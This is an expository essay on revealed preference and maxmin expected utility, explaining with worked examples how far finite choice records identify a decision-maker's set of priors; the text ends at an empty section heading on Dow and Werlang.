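# What finite choices reveal about the prior set of a maxmin decision-maker

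## The maxmin rule, choice records and the prior sets that fit them

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for choosing among options when the chooser has no single probability for each way things could turn out. The chooser considers a set of probability distributions, finds each option's lowest expected value across that set, and takes the option whose lowest value is highest. Economists use the rule to model caution under ambiguity, or uncertainty without known odds. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, calls it arguably the leading theory of such caution.

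An outside observer sees the decision-maker's choices but not the prior set. Revealed preference theory, the branch of economics that infers tastes and beliefs from choices, has difficulty recovering the set because many different sets usually lead to the same choices. Each choice depends only on the distributions in the set that are worst for the options on offer.

### A small example and the formula

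Suppose a grower must decide in spring what to do with a field, and the summer will be either dry or wet. Dry and wet are the *states*: a state is one complete way the uncertain matter could turn out. An *act* is an option, which one describes by listing its outcome in each state, and a *menu* is the collection of acts available when the choice is made. *Utility* is a number for how much the chooser values an outcome. The grower's menu has three acts, with these utilities:

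| Act | Dry summer | Wet summer |
|---|---|---|
| Plant maize | 0 | 10 |
| Plant millet | 8 | 2 |
| Rent out the field | 4 | 4 |

A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states. With two states, a single number p, the probability of a dry summer, determines the prior. Maize has expected utility 10(1 − p), millet has 2 + 6p, and the rent has 4 whatever p is. A grower with one prior who picks the act with the highest expected utility follows *subjective expected utility*. At p = 0.4, that grower plants maize, which has an expected utility of 6.

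A maxmin grower has a *prior set* C, which is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes every average of two of its members). With two states such a set is an interval. The value of an act f is its lowest expected utility over the set:

V(f) = min { Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s)) : P ∈ C }

Here u is utility, f(s) is the outcome of f in state s, and the sum runs over the states. Under the rule, the decision-maker chooses the act with the highest V from the menu.

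Let the interval run from 0.3 to 0.7. Maize does worst when a dry summer is most likely, at p = 0.7, where it is worth 3. Millet does worst at p = 0.3, where it is worth 3.8. Both are less than the rent, so the grower takes the rent. An act's *minimizing prior* is the prior at which its expected utility is lowest, and maize and millet have theirs at opposite ends of the same set. Nobody with a single prior would take this rent, because maize is worth at least 5 when p is 0.5 or less, and millet is worth at least 5 when p is 0.5 or more.

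### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg 1961) introduced the best-known choices of this kind. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1986) motivates the rule with a version that uses two urns, each with 100 balls that are red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and the subject has no information about the mix in urn B. A bet on an urn and a colour pays $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. The typical subject is indifferent between the two colours within each urn, but prefers either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B.

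No single prior fits these preferences. Someone who prefers red from A to red from B must give red from B a probability below one half. If they also prefer black from A to black from B, they must give black from B a probability below one half too, but the two probabilities must add up to one. Ellsberg concluded that one cannot infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately, although the behaviour is deliberate and follows a simple rule.

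A set of priors removes the contradiction. If $100 has a utility of 1, nothing has a utility of 0, and the probability of red from urn B ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, then a bet on either color from B is worth 0.4. The minimizing prior gives red a probability of 0.4 for the bet on red and 0.6 for the bet on black. Both bets on urn A are worth 0.5.

Any interval of positive width centred on one half would yield the same four rankings, though, whether it runs from 0.49 to 0.51 or from 0 to 1. Ellsberg's choices therefore show that a maxmin subject has more than one prior, but not how far apart the priors are.

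### What a complete ranking fixes

Enough comparisons determine the prior set uniquely, which is part of the theorem that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989. Their acts are a little richer than the grower's because each state yields a lottery over outcomes with known odds, so acts can be mixed. An equal mixture of f and g gives, in every state, a coin toss between what f and g yield there. A constant act yields the same lottery in every state.

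The theorem concerns a ranking of all such acts. Most of its axioms are familiar. The ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and the decision-maker is not indifferent among everything (the authors call this last condition non-degeneracy). Two further axioms separate the theory from ordinary expected utility:

- *Certainty-independence.* If f is better than g, it stays better after one mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same constant act, and the reverse holds too. Ordinary expected utility requires this for mixtures with any act at all, which leaves no room for hedging.
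- *Uncertainty aversion.* If f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. In the urn example, an equal mixture of the red and black bets on urn B pays $100 with probability one half whichever ball comes out. It is worth 0.5, more than the 0.4 of either bet alone.

A ranking satisfies the axioms exactly when the maxmin formula reproduces it with some utility function and some closed, convex prior set. The prior set is unique, and the utility function is unique up to its zero and unit, like a temperature scale. The prior set's uniqueness depends on non-degeneracy, because if someone is indifferent among all acts, a constant utility function reproduces their ranking with any prior set.

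The short proof of uniqueness in Gilboa and Schmeidler gives a good idea of how much evidence uniqueness takes. Suppose two different sets, C₁ and C₂, reproduced the same ranking, and let P be a prior in C₁ that is not in C₂. Because C₂ is closed and convex, a flat surface separates P from it. That surface corresponds to an act f whose expected utility at P is lower than its minimum over C₂, so f has a lower value under C₁ than under C₂. Now take the constant act that the decision-maker finds exactly as good as f. Its value is the same under every prior, and hence under both sets, so it cannot equal both values of f. One of the sets therefore does not reproduce the ranking.

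So to tell C₁ from C₂ this way, an observer needs a comparison between an act like f and a constant act whose value lies between the act's values under the two sets. A complete ranking includes such a comparison for every pair of sets, but a list of twenty choices includes one for only a few pairs.

### Why a finite record falls short

Geometrically, an act's utilities, listed state by state, define a direction in the space of priors, and V(f) measures how far the prior set extends along it. V(f) therefore determines a flat boundary that touches the set and has the whole set on one side. Rebuilding the set exactly requires the boundary in every direction.

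Two states are an easy case. Adding the same utility in both states, or multiplying all utilities by a positive number, does not change which prior minimizes an act's expected utility. That leaves only two directions, acts that do better when it is dry and acts that do better when it is wet, and each depends on one end of the interval. With three states the directions form a full circle, and a dozen acts cover at most a dozen points on it.

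Even in a direction that the record does examine, a choice gives a comparison and not a value. If the grower takes the rent over maize, then 10(1 − p) is at most 4 at the top of the interval, so the *upper probability* of a dry summer, the highest that any prior in the set assigns, is at least 0.6. It could be 0.61 or 1. To find it exactly, the observer would have to vary the rent until the grower was indifferent. (The *lower probability* is the corresponding lowest figure, and maize has no bearing on it.)

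*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) points out that someone who picks one alternative might have been just as happy with the other, so complete indifference fits any behaviour. An observer has to rule it out by assumption, for instance by supposing that more money is always better. The paper also remarks that decision theorists who discuss identification usually presume access to the whole preference relation. The 1989 theorem does presume this, but an actual record contains only finitely many choices. The paper gives conditions under which the preferences that fit a growing experiment converge on the true one, though any particular record stops before that limit.

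### Fitting the data, and partial identification

A *data set* is a finite list of observations, each with a menu and the act chosen from it. The menus may be pairs, as in Chambers and colleagues, or budgets, as in Echenique's survey, where each state's payoff has a price and the chooser can buy any combination the budget allows. A prior set *fits* the data, or *rationalizes* them, if in every observation the chosen act's value V is at least as high as that of every other act in the menu, so ties are allowed. The same prior set and utility function must apply to every observation, which is a substantive assumption when the choices are years apart.

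The *identified collection* is the collection of all prior sets that fit the given data under the given assumptions. If the only recorded choice is that the grower picked the rent from the menu of three, the collection consists of every interval that starts at one third or lower and ends at 0.6 or higher. It includes the true interval, 0.3 to 0.7, and the interval from 0 to 1, which represents complete ignorance. This assumes that the utilities in the table are known. If they are unknown, the collection may grow but cannot shrink.

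Econometricians would recognize this as partial identification. The term belongs to a research programme associated with Charles Manski, who studies what data can establish when combined only with defensible assumptions. The usual result is a bound on the quantity of interest. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes the object of study as the values that are observationally equivalent, given the data and the maintained assumptions. Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, stress that point identification, where only one value remains possible, is a special case.

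Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes identification problems, which persist even when the sample grows without bound, from statistical imprecision. The distinction applies well to choice records. If a maxmin grower chooses without error, offering the same three acts a thousand times reveals no more than offering them once, but a different menu might reveal a good deal more.

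One feature is less usual. The unknown quantity in an econometric study is often a number, such as the average effect of a treatment, whereas here each candidate is itself a set. That makes two kinds of width easy to confuse. The width of the prior set describes the decision-maker's own ambiguity, and the spread of the identified collection describes the observer's ignorance. A decision-maker with a very wide prior set could be one whom the observer has pinned down exactly, and one with a single prior could be almost unknown. (The phrase "partially identified ambiguity" in Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, refers to a property of the decision-maker's own set and has nothing to do with inference from choices.)

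Kline and Tamer also distinguish sharp from outer identified sets, which matters for any attempt to summarize a collection by bounds. An identified set is *sharp* if every value in it is compatible with the data and the assumptions. An *outer* identified set excludes only incompatible values but may still contain some. Suppose the grower's only recorded choice is maize over millet. The single prior p = 0.4 fits, since maize is worth 6 there and millet 4.4. The interval from 0 to 0.8 also fits, with both crops worth 2. The interval from 0.4 to 0.8 contains the first set and lies within the second, but it fails because maize is worth 2 and millet 4.4. So even when a collection has a smallest and a largest set, a set between them need not fit.

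### Testing the rule, recovering the set, and doing without it

People ask three things of a choice record, and an answer to one can be a poor guide to the others.

A choice record fails the test of the maxmin rule if no prior set fits every choice in it. If the grower plants maize one year rather than accept a rent worth 4, the upper probability of a dry summer must be at most 0.6. If the grower later turns maize down for a rent worth 3, the upper probability must be at least 0.7, so no prior set fits both years. Strictly preferring urn B for both colours also fails the test, because the lower probabilities of red and black would have to add up to more than one, which is impossible. A chooser who fails the test may still follow the maxmin rule. For example, a forecast may have changed the grower's beliefs between the two springs.

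Most of the revealed preference literature supplies tests, and even these are hard to construct for the maxmin rule. Echenique explains that this is because different priors from the same set may apply to different observations, which gives the theory a lot of freedom to fit them. There is less freedom with two states, because there are only two extreme priors and the state in which the chosen act pays less determines which one applies. For more than two states, the exact characterizations in his 2019 survey cover only risk-neutral decision-makers, whose utility is proportional to money.

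The recovery question is which prior sets fit a choice record. Passing the test guarantees only that the identified collection contains at least one prior set. The Ellsberg subject passes, and the prior sets in the identified collection range from intervals of almost no width to total ignorance about urn B.

A single prior is a prior set with one member, so every record that fits subjective expected utility also fits the maxmin rule. Passing the maxmin test is therefore not evidence of ambiguity aversion by itself. The evidence comes from records that fit the maxmin rule but no single prior, such as the choice of the rent over both crops. A record that fits a single prior does not rule out a prior set with several members. If the grower's prior set had run from 0.3 to 0.5, maize would have been worth 5, the rent 4 and millet 3.8, and the grower would have planted maize. A grower with the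 single prior p = 0.4 would also plant maize, so that choice alone cannot distinguish the two growers.

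## The smallest and largest prior sets that fit choices at known prices

The grower's decision to plant maize reveals little partly because the grower had only three acts to choose from. In a market with contracts that pay out in a dry summer and others that pay out in a wet one, the grower could buy any mixture of the two, and each purchase would be a choice of one act over infinitely many others. Chambers, Echenique and Saito (2016), in *Testing theories of financial decision making*, work out which records of such purchases fit the maxmin rule when utility is linear in money. Their condition is short enough to check by hand, and it leads to an exact description of the identified collection, with a smallest prior set and a largest one.

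### Prices and budgets

Suppose each state has a security that pays one unit of money if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. A portfolio of these securities gives a payoff in every state, so it is an act. In observation k the securities have positive prices pᵏ, and the buyer picks the act xᵏ. The menu is the budget, which consists of every act that costs no more than xᵏ at those prices.

Two assumptions matter a great deal. Payoffs may be negative, so a buyer can sell a security short and owe money in that state. And the buyer is risk-neutral. (Later tests drop the second assumption, such as the one that Demuynck and Staner (2024), in *A Revealed Preference Test for Choquet and Max-Min Expected Utility*, developed without assuming any particular form of utility.)

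*Normalized prices* are the prices in one observation divided by their sum. If a dry-summer contract costs 3 and a wet-summer contract costs 2, the normalized prices are 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing by the sum does not change which acts the buyer can afford, but it gives the prices the form of a prior, since they are now positive numbers that add up to one. Here πᵏ denotes the normalized prices in observation k, and π denotes a prior. The product πᵏ · xᵏ is the sum over states of price times payoff. It is both the cost of xᵏ and the expected payoff of xᵏ for someone whose probabilities equal the normalized prices.

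An act that pays the same amount c in every state costs c at normalized prices. A decision-maker who buys xᵏ could therefore instead have bought a sure payoff equal to its cost, πᵏ · xᵏ.

### The condition for a maxmin buyer

According to Theorem 2 of Chambers, Echenique and Saito, some risk-neutral maxmin buyer fits the record exactly when

πᵏ · xᵏ ≤ πˡ · xᵏ for every pair of observations k and l.

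In words, each chosen act costs no more at the prices where the buyer chose it than at the normalized prices of any other observation.

To show that the condition is enough, we can take as the prior set the *convex hull* of the observed prices, the set of all their weighted averages. An expected payoff is linear in the prior, so its minimum over the hull occurs at one of the observed prices. By the condition, the minimum for xᵏ occurs at πᵏ, so the value of xᵏ is πᵏ · xᵏ, which is its cost. Any other act in the budget has an expected payoff at πᵏ no higher than that cost, so its lowest expected payoff is no higher either. Therefore xᵏ is a best choice, and the same argument works for every observation.

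A record that violates the condition shows why it is necessary. Suppose there are three states. At prices (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) the buyer picks (20, 10, 0), and at prices (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) the buyer picks (0, 10, 20). Each act costs 13 where the buyer chose it, but (20, 10, 0) would have cost only 7 at the second prices. The buyer chose (20, 10, 0) over a sure 13 at the first prices, so a maxmin buyer must value it at 13 or more. At the second prices, the buyer could add (20, 10, 0) to any portfolio and pay for it by giving up 7 in every state. This swap costs nothing and raises the lowest expected payoff by at least 6, because the lowest expected value of a sum is never below the sum of the lowest expected values. So (0, 10, 20) was not a best choice, and the buyer could keep improving on it by repeating the swap.

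The proof in the paper covers more than maxmin buyers. It assumes only that more desirable acts are always close at hand and that the buyer's ranking has two further properties. *Translation invariance* means that adding the same sure payment to two acts does not change which one the buyer prefers, and *homotheticity* means that multiplying both by the same positive number does not change it either. (With linear utility, the two together do the work of certainty-independence in the 1989 theorem.)

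In the same example, homotheticity implies that a buyer who picks (0, 10, 20) at the second prices would also pick a tiny fraction of it on a tiny budget. Translation invariance then implies that, on a budget larger by 10, the buyer would pick that fraction plus 10 in every state. This act is very close to a sure 10, and the buyer would pick it at the second prices even though (20, 10, 0) costs only 7. But at the first prices the buyer picked (20, 10, 0), at a cost of 13, when the near-sure 10 cost about 10. The buyer thus strictly prefers each act to the other, which no consistent ranking allows.

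### Every prior set that fits

The theorem determines whether any prior set fits a record. The complete list of sets that fit follows from the theorem and its ingredients in two steps.

Any closed, convex prior set C that fits the choices must contain every observed price πᵏ. If πᵏ lay outside C, some act would have a lower expected payoff at πᵏ than at any prior in C, as in the uniqueness proof of Gilboa and Schmeidler. The act's expected payoff at πᵏ is its cost, so subtracting that cost from its payoff in every state gives an act that costs nothing and has a positive value for the buyer. Adding this new act to xᵏ would give a better act for the same money, so xᵏ could not have been a best choice.

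The buyer could have had πᵏ · xᵏ for certain but chose xᵏ, so the value of xᵏ is at least πᵏ · xᵏ. The value is also at most πᵏ · xᵏ, because πᵏ is in C. So πᵏ is a minimizing prior at xᵏ, meaning that no prior in C gives xᵏ a lower expected payoff.

Any set that fits must then contain the hull of the observed prices and lie inside

L = { π : π · xᵏ ≥ πᵏ · xᵏ for every observation k }.

Conversely, every closed, convex set between the two fits. The earlier argument for the hull needs only that πᵏ belongs to the set and minimizes the expected payoff of xᵏ there, and both hold for any set in between. The identified collection is therefore

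{ C closed and convex : hull of the πᵏ ⊆ C ⊆ L }.

The hull is the *smallest set* and L is the *largest set*. The theorem's condition holds exactly when the hull lies inside L.

Here any set between the smallest and largest fitting sets also fits, which was not true of the grower's choice of maize over millet. The bounds are sharp in the sense of Kline and Tamer.

Purchases at known prices also reveal exact values, which the grower's choice between maize and the rent did not. When a buyer picks xᵏ from a budget, every set in the collection assigns xᵏ the value πᵏ · xᵏ. Each purchase of a non-constant act identifies a point of the prior set and a flat surface that touches the set at that point. Even the smallest set that fits the choices must contain all these points, and the surfaces limit how far the largest set can extend.

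Economists also use this construction to study firms. Varian, in *Goodness-of-fit in optimizing models*, describes a test of whether a firm minimizes its costs. The firm's inputs must cost no more, at the prices it faces, than the inputs of any other observed plan that produces at least as much. This inequality has the same form as the one in Theorem 2, with the roles of prices and quantities exchanged. The buyer's act corresponds to the input prices, the prior set to the firm's unobserved technology, and the minimizing prior to the cost-minimizing inputs. Varian (1984), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis*, uses such data to estimate the technology as well as to test the model. According to Briec, Kerstens and Vanden Eeckaut (2004), the approach leads to inner and outer approximations of the technology.

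Some definitions of the maxmin rule, including the one in Echenique's survey, require every prior in the set to give every state a positive probability. The hull always meets this requirement because all prices are positive. The largest set, L, may not meet it, and then the collection contains sets arbitrarily close to L but not L itself.

### Two purchases with three states

Suppose a buyer makes these two purchases:

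| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices π¹ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Act x¹ | 0 | 10 | 20 | 7 |
| Prices π² | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | |
| Act x² | 20 | 10 | 0 | 7 |

In each observation, the buyer takes most of the payoff in the cheapest state. Each act would have cost 13 at the other observation's prices, so the record passes the test.

The smallest set is the line segment from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). For the largest set, the first purchase requires 10π₂ + 20π₃ ≥ 7 and the second requires 20π₁ + 10π₂ ≥ 7. Since the probabilities add up to one, these inequalities together mean that the probabilities of states 1 and 3 differ by at most 0.3. The two sets give the following ranges.

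| Probability of | Smallest set | Largest set |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.65 |
| State 2 | exactly 0.3 | 0 to 1 |
| State 3 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.65 |

In the triangle of all possible priors, the largest set covers 51 per cent of the area and the smallest is a line, which has no area.

The gap between the smallest and largest sets is widest for state 2. Both purchases pay 10 there, halfway between their payoffs in the other two states. Moving probability into state 2 in equal amounts from states 1 and 3 therefore leaves the expected payoff of both acts unchanged, so the observer can't infer from either purchase how far such a move could go. The smallest set gives state 2 a probability of exactly 0.3 because that was its market price both times. Someone who reported this set as a best estimate would conclude that the buyer sees no ambiguity about state 2, which nothing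 in the record supports. A bet that pays 10 in state 2 is worth 3 under the smallest set and 0 under the largest, so the record leaves open whether the buyer would give it up for a sure 1.

The decision-maker now makes a third purchase, buying (10, 0, 10) for 5 at prices (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). This act would have cost 7 at either of the earlier prices, and the earlier acts would have cost 9 and 11 at the new prices, so the record still passes. The smallest set grows to include the new prices, which raises its highest probability for state 2 to 0.5. The largest set shrinks because 10(1 − π₂) must now be at least 5, which lowers its highest probability for state 2 to 0.5, so the upper probability of state 2 is exactly 0.5. The lower probability could still be anything from 0 to 0.3, since no purchase has tested it.

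Outside information can narrow the gap between the largest and smallest sets even more than an extra purchase can. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which subjects knew that one of three states had probability one third, but not how the other two states split the remaining two thirds. If the buyer in the example knew that state 2 had probability 0.3, and the observer could rely on the buyer using that figure, the largest set would shrink to the smallest, and two purchases would identify the prior set completely. The probabilities of states 1 and 3 would sum to 0.7 and differ by at most 0.3, so each would range from 0.2 to 0.5.

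Dembo and colleagues construct a similar pair of choices, in which the buyer takes the highest payoff in the state with the known probability although another state's security is cheaper. They prove that no single prior that respects the known probability can explain this pattern, whatever the shape of utility, provided the buyer never passes up a better distribution of payoffs. The pair in the table is weaker evidence against a single prior. It rules one out if utility is linear, because the smallest set has more than one member, but a risk-averse buyer who gives each state a probability of one third could have made the same two purchases.

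The ranges also depend on assuming the maxmin rule. The related α-maxmin rule takes a weighted average of an act's lowest and highest expected utility over the prior set. In the setting with one known probability, Dembo and colleagues describe a decision-maker who considers every division of the remaining two thirds between the uncertain states and puts a weight of three quarters on the lowest value. This person ranks acts exactly as a maxmin decision-maker would if the probability of each uncertain state ranged only from one sixth to one half. An observer who assumes the maxmin rule would therefore recover the narrower set, and could not discover the mistake by observing more choices.

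### One endpoint at a time with two states

With two states the algebra becomes very simple. Let q be the normalized price of a contract that pays in a dry summer, and suppose the grower buys an act that pays a when it is dry and b when it is wet. For each probability p of a dry summer in the prior set, the inequality that defines L becomes

(p − q)(a − b) ≥ 0.

If the act pays less in a dry summer, then a − b is negative and no p in the set can exceed q. But q itself is in the set, so q is exactly the upper probability of a dry summer. If the act pays more in a dry summer, q is exactly the lower probability, however much more it pays, even if the difference is one penny.

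Suppose the grower buys (2, 12) when q is 0.7 and (12, 2) when q is 0.3. Both acts cost 5. The first purchase fixes the upper endpoint at 0.7 and the second fixes the lower endpoint at 0.3, so the smallest and largest sets coincide and the observer knows the prior set exactly. In the three-state example, two purchases left half the triangle unresolved.

A constant act reveals much less. If a equals b, the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 and excludes nothing, so we learn only that q lies in the interval. A grower who takes a sure payoff when q is 0.5 could have the single prior 0.5 or be completely ignorant about the summer. With any number of states, a constant choice can enlarge the smallest set but never shrinks the largest. A second constant choice at a different price adds information. If the grower takes a sure payoff at both 0.35 and 0.65, the interval must contain both prices, which rules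 out a single prior as long as utility is linear.

We should also expect a maxmin buyer to choose mostly constant acts. Dembo and colleagues point out that indifference curves in these models have a kink where the payoffs in the ambiguous states are equal, so acts with equal payoffs are the best choice over a range of prices. For a risk-neutral grower whose interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7, that range is every price between those two numbers. The grower is willing to buy an unequal act only at a price of exactly 0.3 or 0.7, and even then is indifferent between it and a constant act. Beyond those prices, there is no best act if short sales are unlimited. When a dry-summer contract costs 0.8, the grower gains by selling one and buying four wet-summer contracts with the proceeds, and doing this twice doubles the gain.

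The theory that gives exact endpoints allows unequal purchases at only two prices, so it is very easy to refute. If the grower buys more wet-summer than dry-summer contracts at a price of 0.6 and again at 0.7, both prices would have to be the upper endpoint, so no prior set fits. Yet a grower who buys (4, 6) at 0.6 and (3, 9) at 0.7 seems sensible, since they shift further away from dry-summer contracts as those become more expensive. Theorem 1 in Chambers, Echenique and Saito accommodates this grower because it covers *variational preferences*. A buyer with these preferences adds a penalty to the expected payoff under each prior before taking the lowest total, so less plausible priors count for less. Such preferences can fit the grower's choices because they need not be homothetic, which means the size of a purchase may matter.

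### Purchases when payoffs cannot fall below zero

Most experiments do not let subjects owe money. The budgets in Echenique's survey and in the experiment that Dembo and colleagues use exclude negative payoffs. The argument that put each observed price in the prior set then needs more care, because the swap that improves on xᵏ might push a payoff below zero. If every payoff of xᵏ is positive, a small enough fraction of the swap keeps them all positive, and the argument still holds. The difficulty arises at *corners*, where the buyer chooses a payoff of zero in some state and may have wanted a negative one.

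The grower with the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 has 2 to spend when a dry-summer contract costs 0.8 and a wet-summer contract costs 0.2. The grower spends everything on ten wet-summer contracts, the bundle (0, 10), because even at p = 0.7 these are worth 3, which beats a sure 2. With short sales, the grower would have bought more of them. The purchase shows only that the upper probability of a dry summer is at most 0.8, and the single prior p = 0.1 would fit it just as well. An observer who forgot about the ban on short sales would conclude that the upper probability is exactly 0.8, when it is really 0.7.

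Ruling out negative payoffs doesn't change the largest set. The buyer can still afford the sure payoff, so xᵏ must still be worth at least its cost at every prior in the set. But the inner bound no longer holds at corners. In the three-state example, both acts have a payoff of zero in one state, and if the budgets had excluded negative payoffs, the single prior (2/7, 3/7, 2/7) would fit both purchases. At the first prices, a unit of money spent on state 2 or state 3 buys an expected payoff of about 1.43, while a unit spent on state 1 buys only 0.57. Someone with this prior would buy nothing in state 1 and would be indifferent between all ways of splitting the money between the other two states, including the one that gives (0, 10, 20). The same argument applies to the second purchase, with states 1 and 3 swapped.

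That prior gives state 2 a probability of 3/7, so it does not lie on the segment that was previously the smallest set. The segment still fits the choices, but so does this prior alone, so the choices are no longer evidence against a single prior. The two sets have no prior in common, so the identified collection has no smallest set. If the buyer had instead chosen (5, 15, 25) and (25, 15, 5) on correspondingly larger budgets, no payoff would have been zero, and all the earlier conclusions would hold. An experimenter therefore has reason to check for zero payoffs before computing any hull.

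With two states, constant and corner choices together still bound the upper probability of a dry summer reasonably well. It is at least 0.6 if the grower takes a sure payoff when a dry-summer contract costs 0.6, and at most 0.8 if the grower buys only wet-summer contracts when the dry-summer contract costs 0.8. Offering prices between these would narrow the gap further, without requiring the grower to buy an unequal act at the exact endpoint. This is probably the more realistic way to learn about a risk-neutral maxmin buyer, because a randomly drawn price would rarely land on the endpoint, 0.7.

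### Uncertainty aversion has no separate test here

Chambers, Echenique and Saito show that a record fits a risk-neutral maxmin buyer exactly when it fits some ranking that is translation invariant and homothetic, and in which every act has a better one arbitrarily close to it. These properties don't include uncertainty aversion, a taste for hedging that Gilboa and Schmeidler needed as a separate axiom. So any record of purchases from these budgets that fits the other properties also fits uncertainty aversion. Chambers and colleagues conclude that under their maintained hypotheses, uncertainty aversion "has no content for behavior".

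A buyer with the opposite attitude judges each act by its highest expected payoff over a set with several priors. At any prices, at least one of those priors differs from the prices, and under that prior some act that costs nothing has a positive expected payoff. If short sales are unlimited, the buyer always wants more of that act and never settles on a best purchase, so there is no record of choices that could be evidence against uncertainty aversion.

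Afriat's theorem, the central result on consumer choice in Echenique's survey, is similar. If a finite record of purchases fits some utility function for which a better bundle is always nearby, it also fits an increasing and concave one, so concavity alone cannot be tested on such data.

Purchases from budgets can still refute the maxmin rule, as those of the buyer who twice favoured the most expensive state did, and under linear utility they can also rule out a single prior. They cannot test the preference for hedging separately from the rest of the theory, but choices between a few fixed bets can, because a person who dislikes hedging has a best choice among them, such as betting on Ellsberg's urn B whichever colour wins.

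## What a choice between a few fixed options reveals

Most recorded decisions involve no prices. A regulator deciding whether to approve a drug, or a parliament voting on a bill, has only two or three acts to choose from. In the theory of Chambers and colleagues, buyers could always have bought a little more or less of anything, which is why each unequal purchase identified a point on the boundary of the prior set. Someone choosing between fixed acts can't make small adjustments, so an observer learns much less.

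### One inequality between two minima

If a maxmin decision-maker with prior set C chooses f over g, the observer learns that

min { expected utility of f under P : P ∈ C } ≥ min { expected utility of g under Q : Q ∈ C }.

The letters P and Q differ because the two minima may occur at different priors. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) compare maxmin with a stricter rule, unanimity, which ranks f above g only if f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every prior in the set. They treat unanimity as the standard for choices that one could justify to other people, and maxmin as a way to decide when unanimity gives no answer. A maxmin choice restricts only the two minimum expected utilities, whereas a choice under unanimity would restrict every prior in the set.

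The grower's choice between maize and millet illustrates the difference. If the probability of a dry summer runs from a to b, maize is worth 10(1 − b) and millet is worth 2 + 6a. Planting maize therefore shows that

10b + 6a ≤ 8.

This is why the interval from 0.4 to 0.8 did not fit the choice, although both a smaller set and a larger one did. The choice determines neither endpoint. The upper endpoint could be as high as 0.8 and the lower as high as 0.5, but a high value for one requires a low value for the other.

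If a maxmin decision-maker chooses f over g, at least one prior in the set must make f as good as g or better. The prior that minimizes g's expected utility always does, because f's expected utility there is at least f's minimum, which is at least g's minimum. At other priors in the set, g may have the higher expected utility. For example, a grower whose interval runs from 0.1 to 0.7 plants maize, although millet has the higher expected utility at every prior above 0.5.

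### Approving or refusing a technology

Suppose a regulator must approve or refuse a technology that might cause an accident. Approval has a utility of 1 if there is no accident and −99 if there is one, and refusal has a utility of 0 either way. In the regulator's prior set, the probability of an accident ranges from a to b. At probability p, approval has an expected utility of 1 − 100p, which is lowest at b. Refusal therefore shows that b is at least 0.01, and approval shows that b is at most 0.01.

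Neither choice reveals anything about a, except that a cannot exceed b. A regulator who refuses might be certain that the probability is 0.5, be completely ignorant, or consider anything from one in a million to 2 per cent possible. If the regulator has a single prior, we can safely infer from a refusal that they believe the risk is at least 1 per cent, but this inference is not safe when the regulator has more than one prior.

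Approval is the more informative choice here. Since no prior exceeds b, approval puts every prior in the set at or below 0.01, whereas refusal requires only one prior at or above it. If we plot each possible interval as a point with coordinates a and b, the points fill a triangle. Approval leaves one ten-thousandth of its area and refusal leaves almost all the rest. (The areas say nothing about how likely any interval is.)

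The same asymmetry holds whenever one of two acts is constant, with utility c. A maxmin decision-maker compares c with the uncertain act's lowest expected utility, so choosing the uncertain act shows that its expected utility is at least c under every prior, while choosing the constant act shows only that it is at most c under some prior. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues assume a similar axiom, Caution, under which the decision-maker takes the constant act unless the uncertain one is at least as good under every prior. They acknowledge that this is a demanding assumption and that critics often call it unreasonable to judge an act by its worst case.

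If approval gains G without an accident and loses L with one, the threshold for the upper probability b is G/(G + L). Suppose the gain is 1, and the regulator refuses when the possible loss is 99 but approves a version of the technology with an equally likely accident and a possible loss of 19. Then b is between 0.01 and 0.05. More decisions with different stakes could narrow that range as far as one likes, but the lower probability a could still be 0.

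### Acts that do better when the event occurs

As with the grower's crops, choices about an act that does worse if the event occurs give information only about b. To learn about a, the observer needs to see someone accept or reject an act that does better if the event occurs. Suppose an investor with no other stake in the technology can pay 1 for a contract that returns 100 if there is an accident. The expected net return is 100p − 1, which is lowest when p = a, so buying the contract shows that a is at least 0.01 and declining it shows that a is at most 0.01.

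One might expect precautions to test a as well, since they help most when the bad event happens. Usually they do not. Consider a town that would lose 100 in a flood and can buy pumps for 1 that halve the damage:

| Act | No flood | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −100 |
| Buy pumps | −1 | −51 |
| Insure in full | −1 | −1 |
| Over-insure | −2 | 48 |

Even with pumps, the town is worse off if it floods than if it doesn't, so the minimizing prior is b both for buying pumps and for doing nothing. Buying pumps rather than doing nothing therefore shows that b is at least 0.02, and buying full insurance rather than doing nothing shows that b is at least 0.01. Neither purchase sets a lower bound on a.

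Over-insurance leaves the town better off in a flood, so its value, 50a − 2, depends on the lower probability, a. If the only alternative is to do nothing, a town that over-insures might still have a lower probability of 0, as long as b is at least 0.02. Full insurance must also be available for the choice to test a by itself. Over-insuring then shows that 50a − 2 is at least −1, so a is at least 0.02. Few towns over-insure, so a long record of sensible precautions could be evidence only about upper probabilities.

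The town's example also shows why an observer has to know the whole outcome of each act and not just the difference between acts. Anything that two acts have in common cancels out under expected utility, but Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues point out that it may not under maxmin, because the common part can hedge one act and not the other. For example, a bet on red from Ellsberg's urn B hedges a bet on black but not a second bet on red. Similarly, what a decision to buy a flood contract reveals depends on whether the buyer lives by the river or on a hill.

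### Dow and Werlang's range of prices without trade

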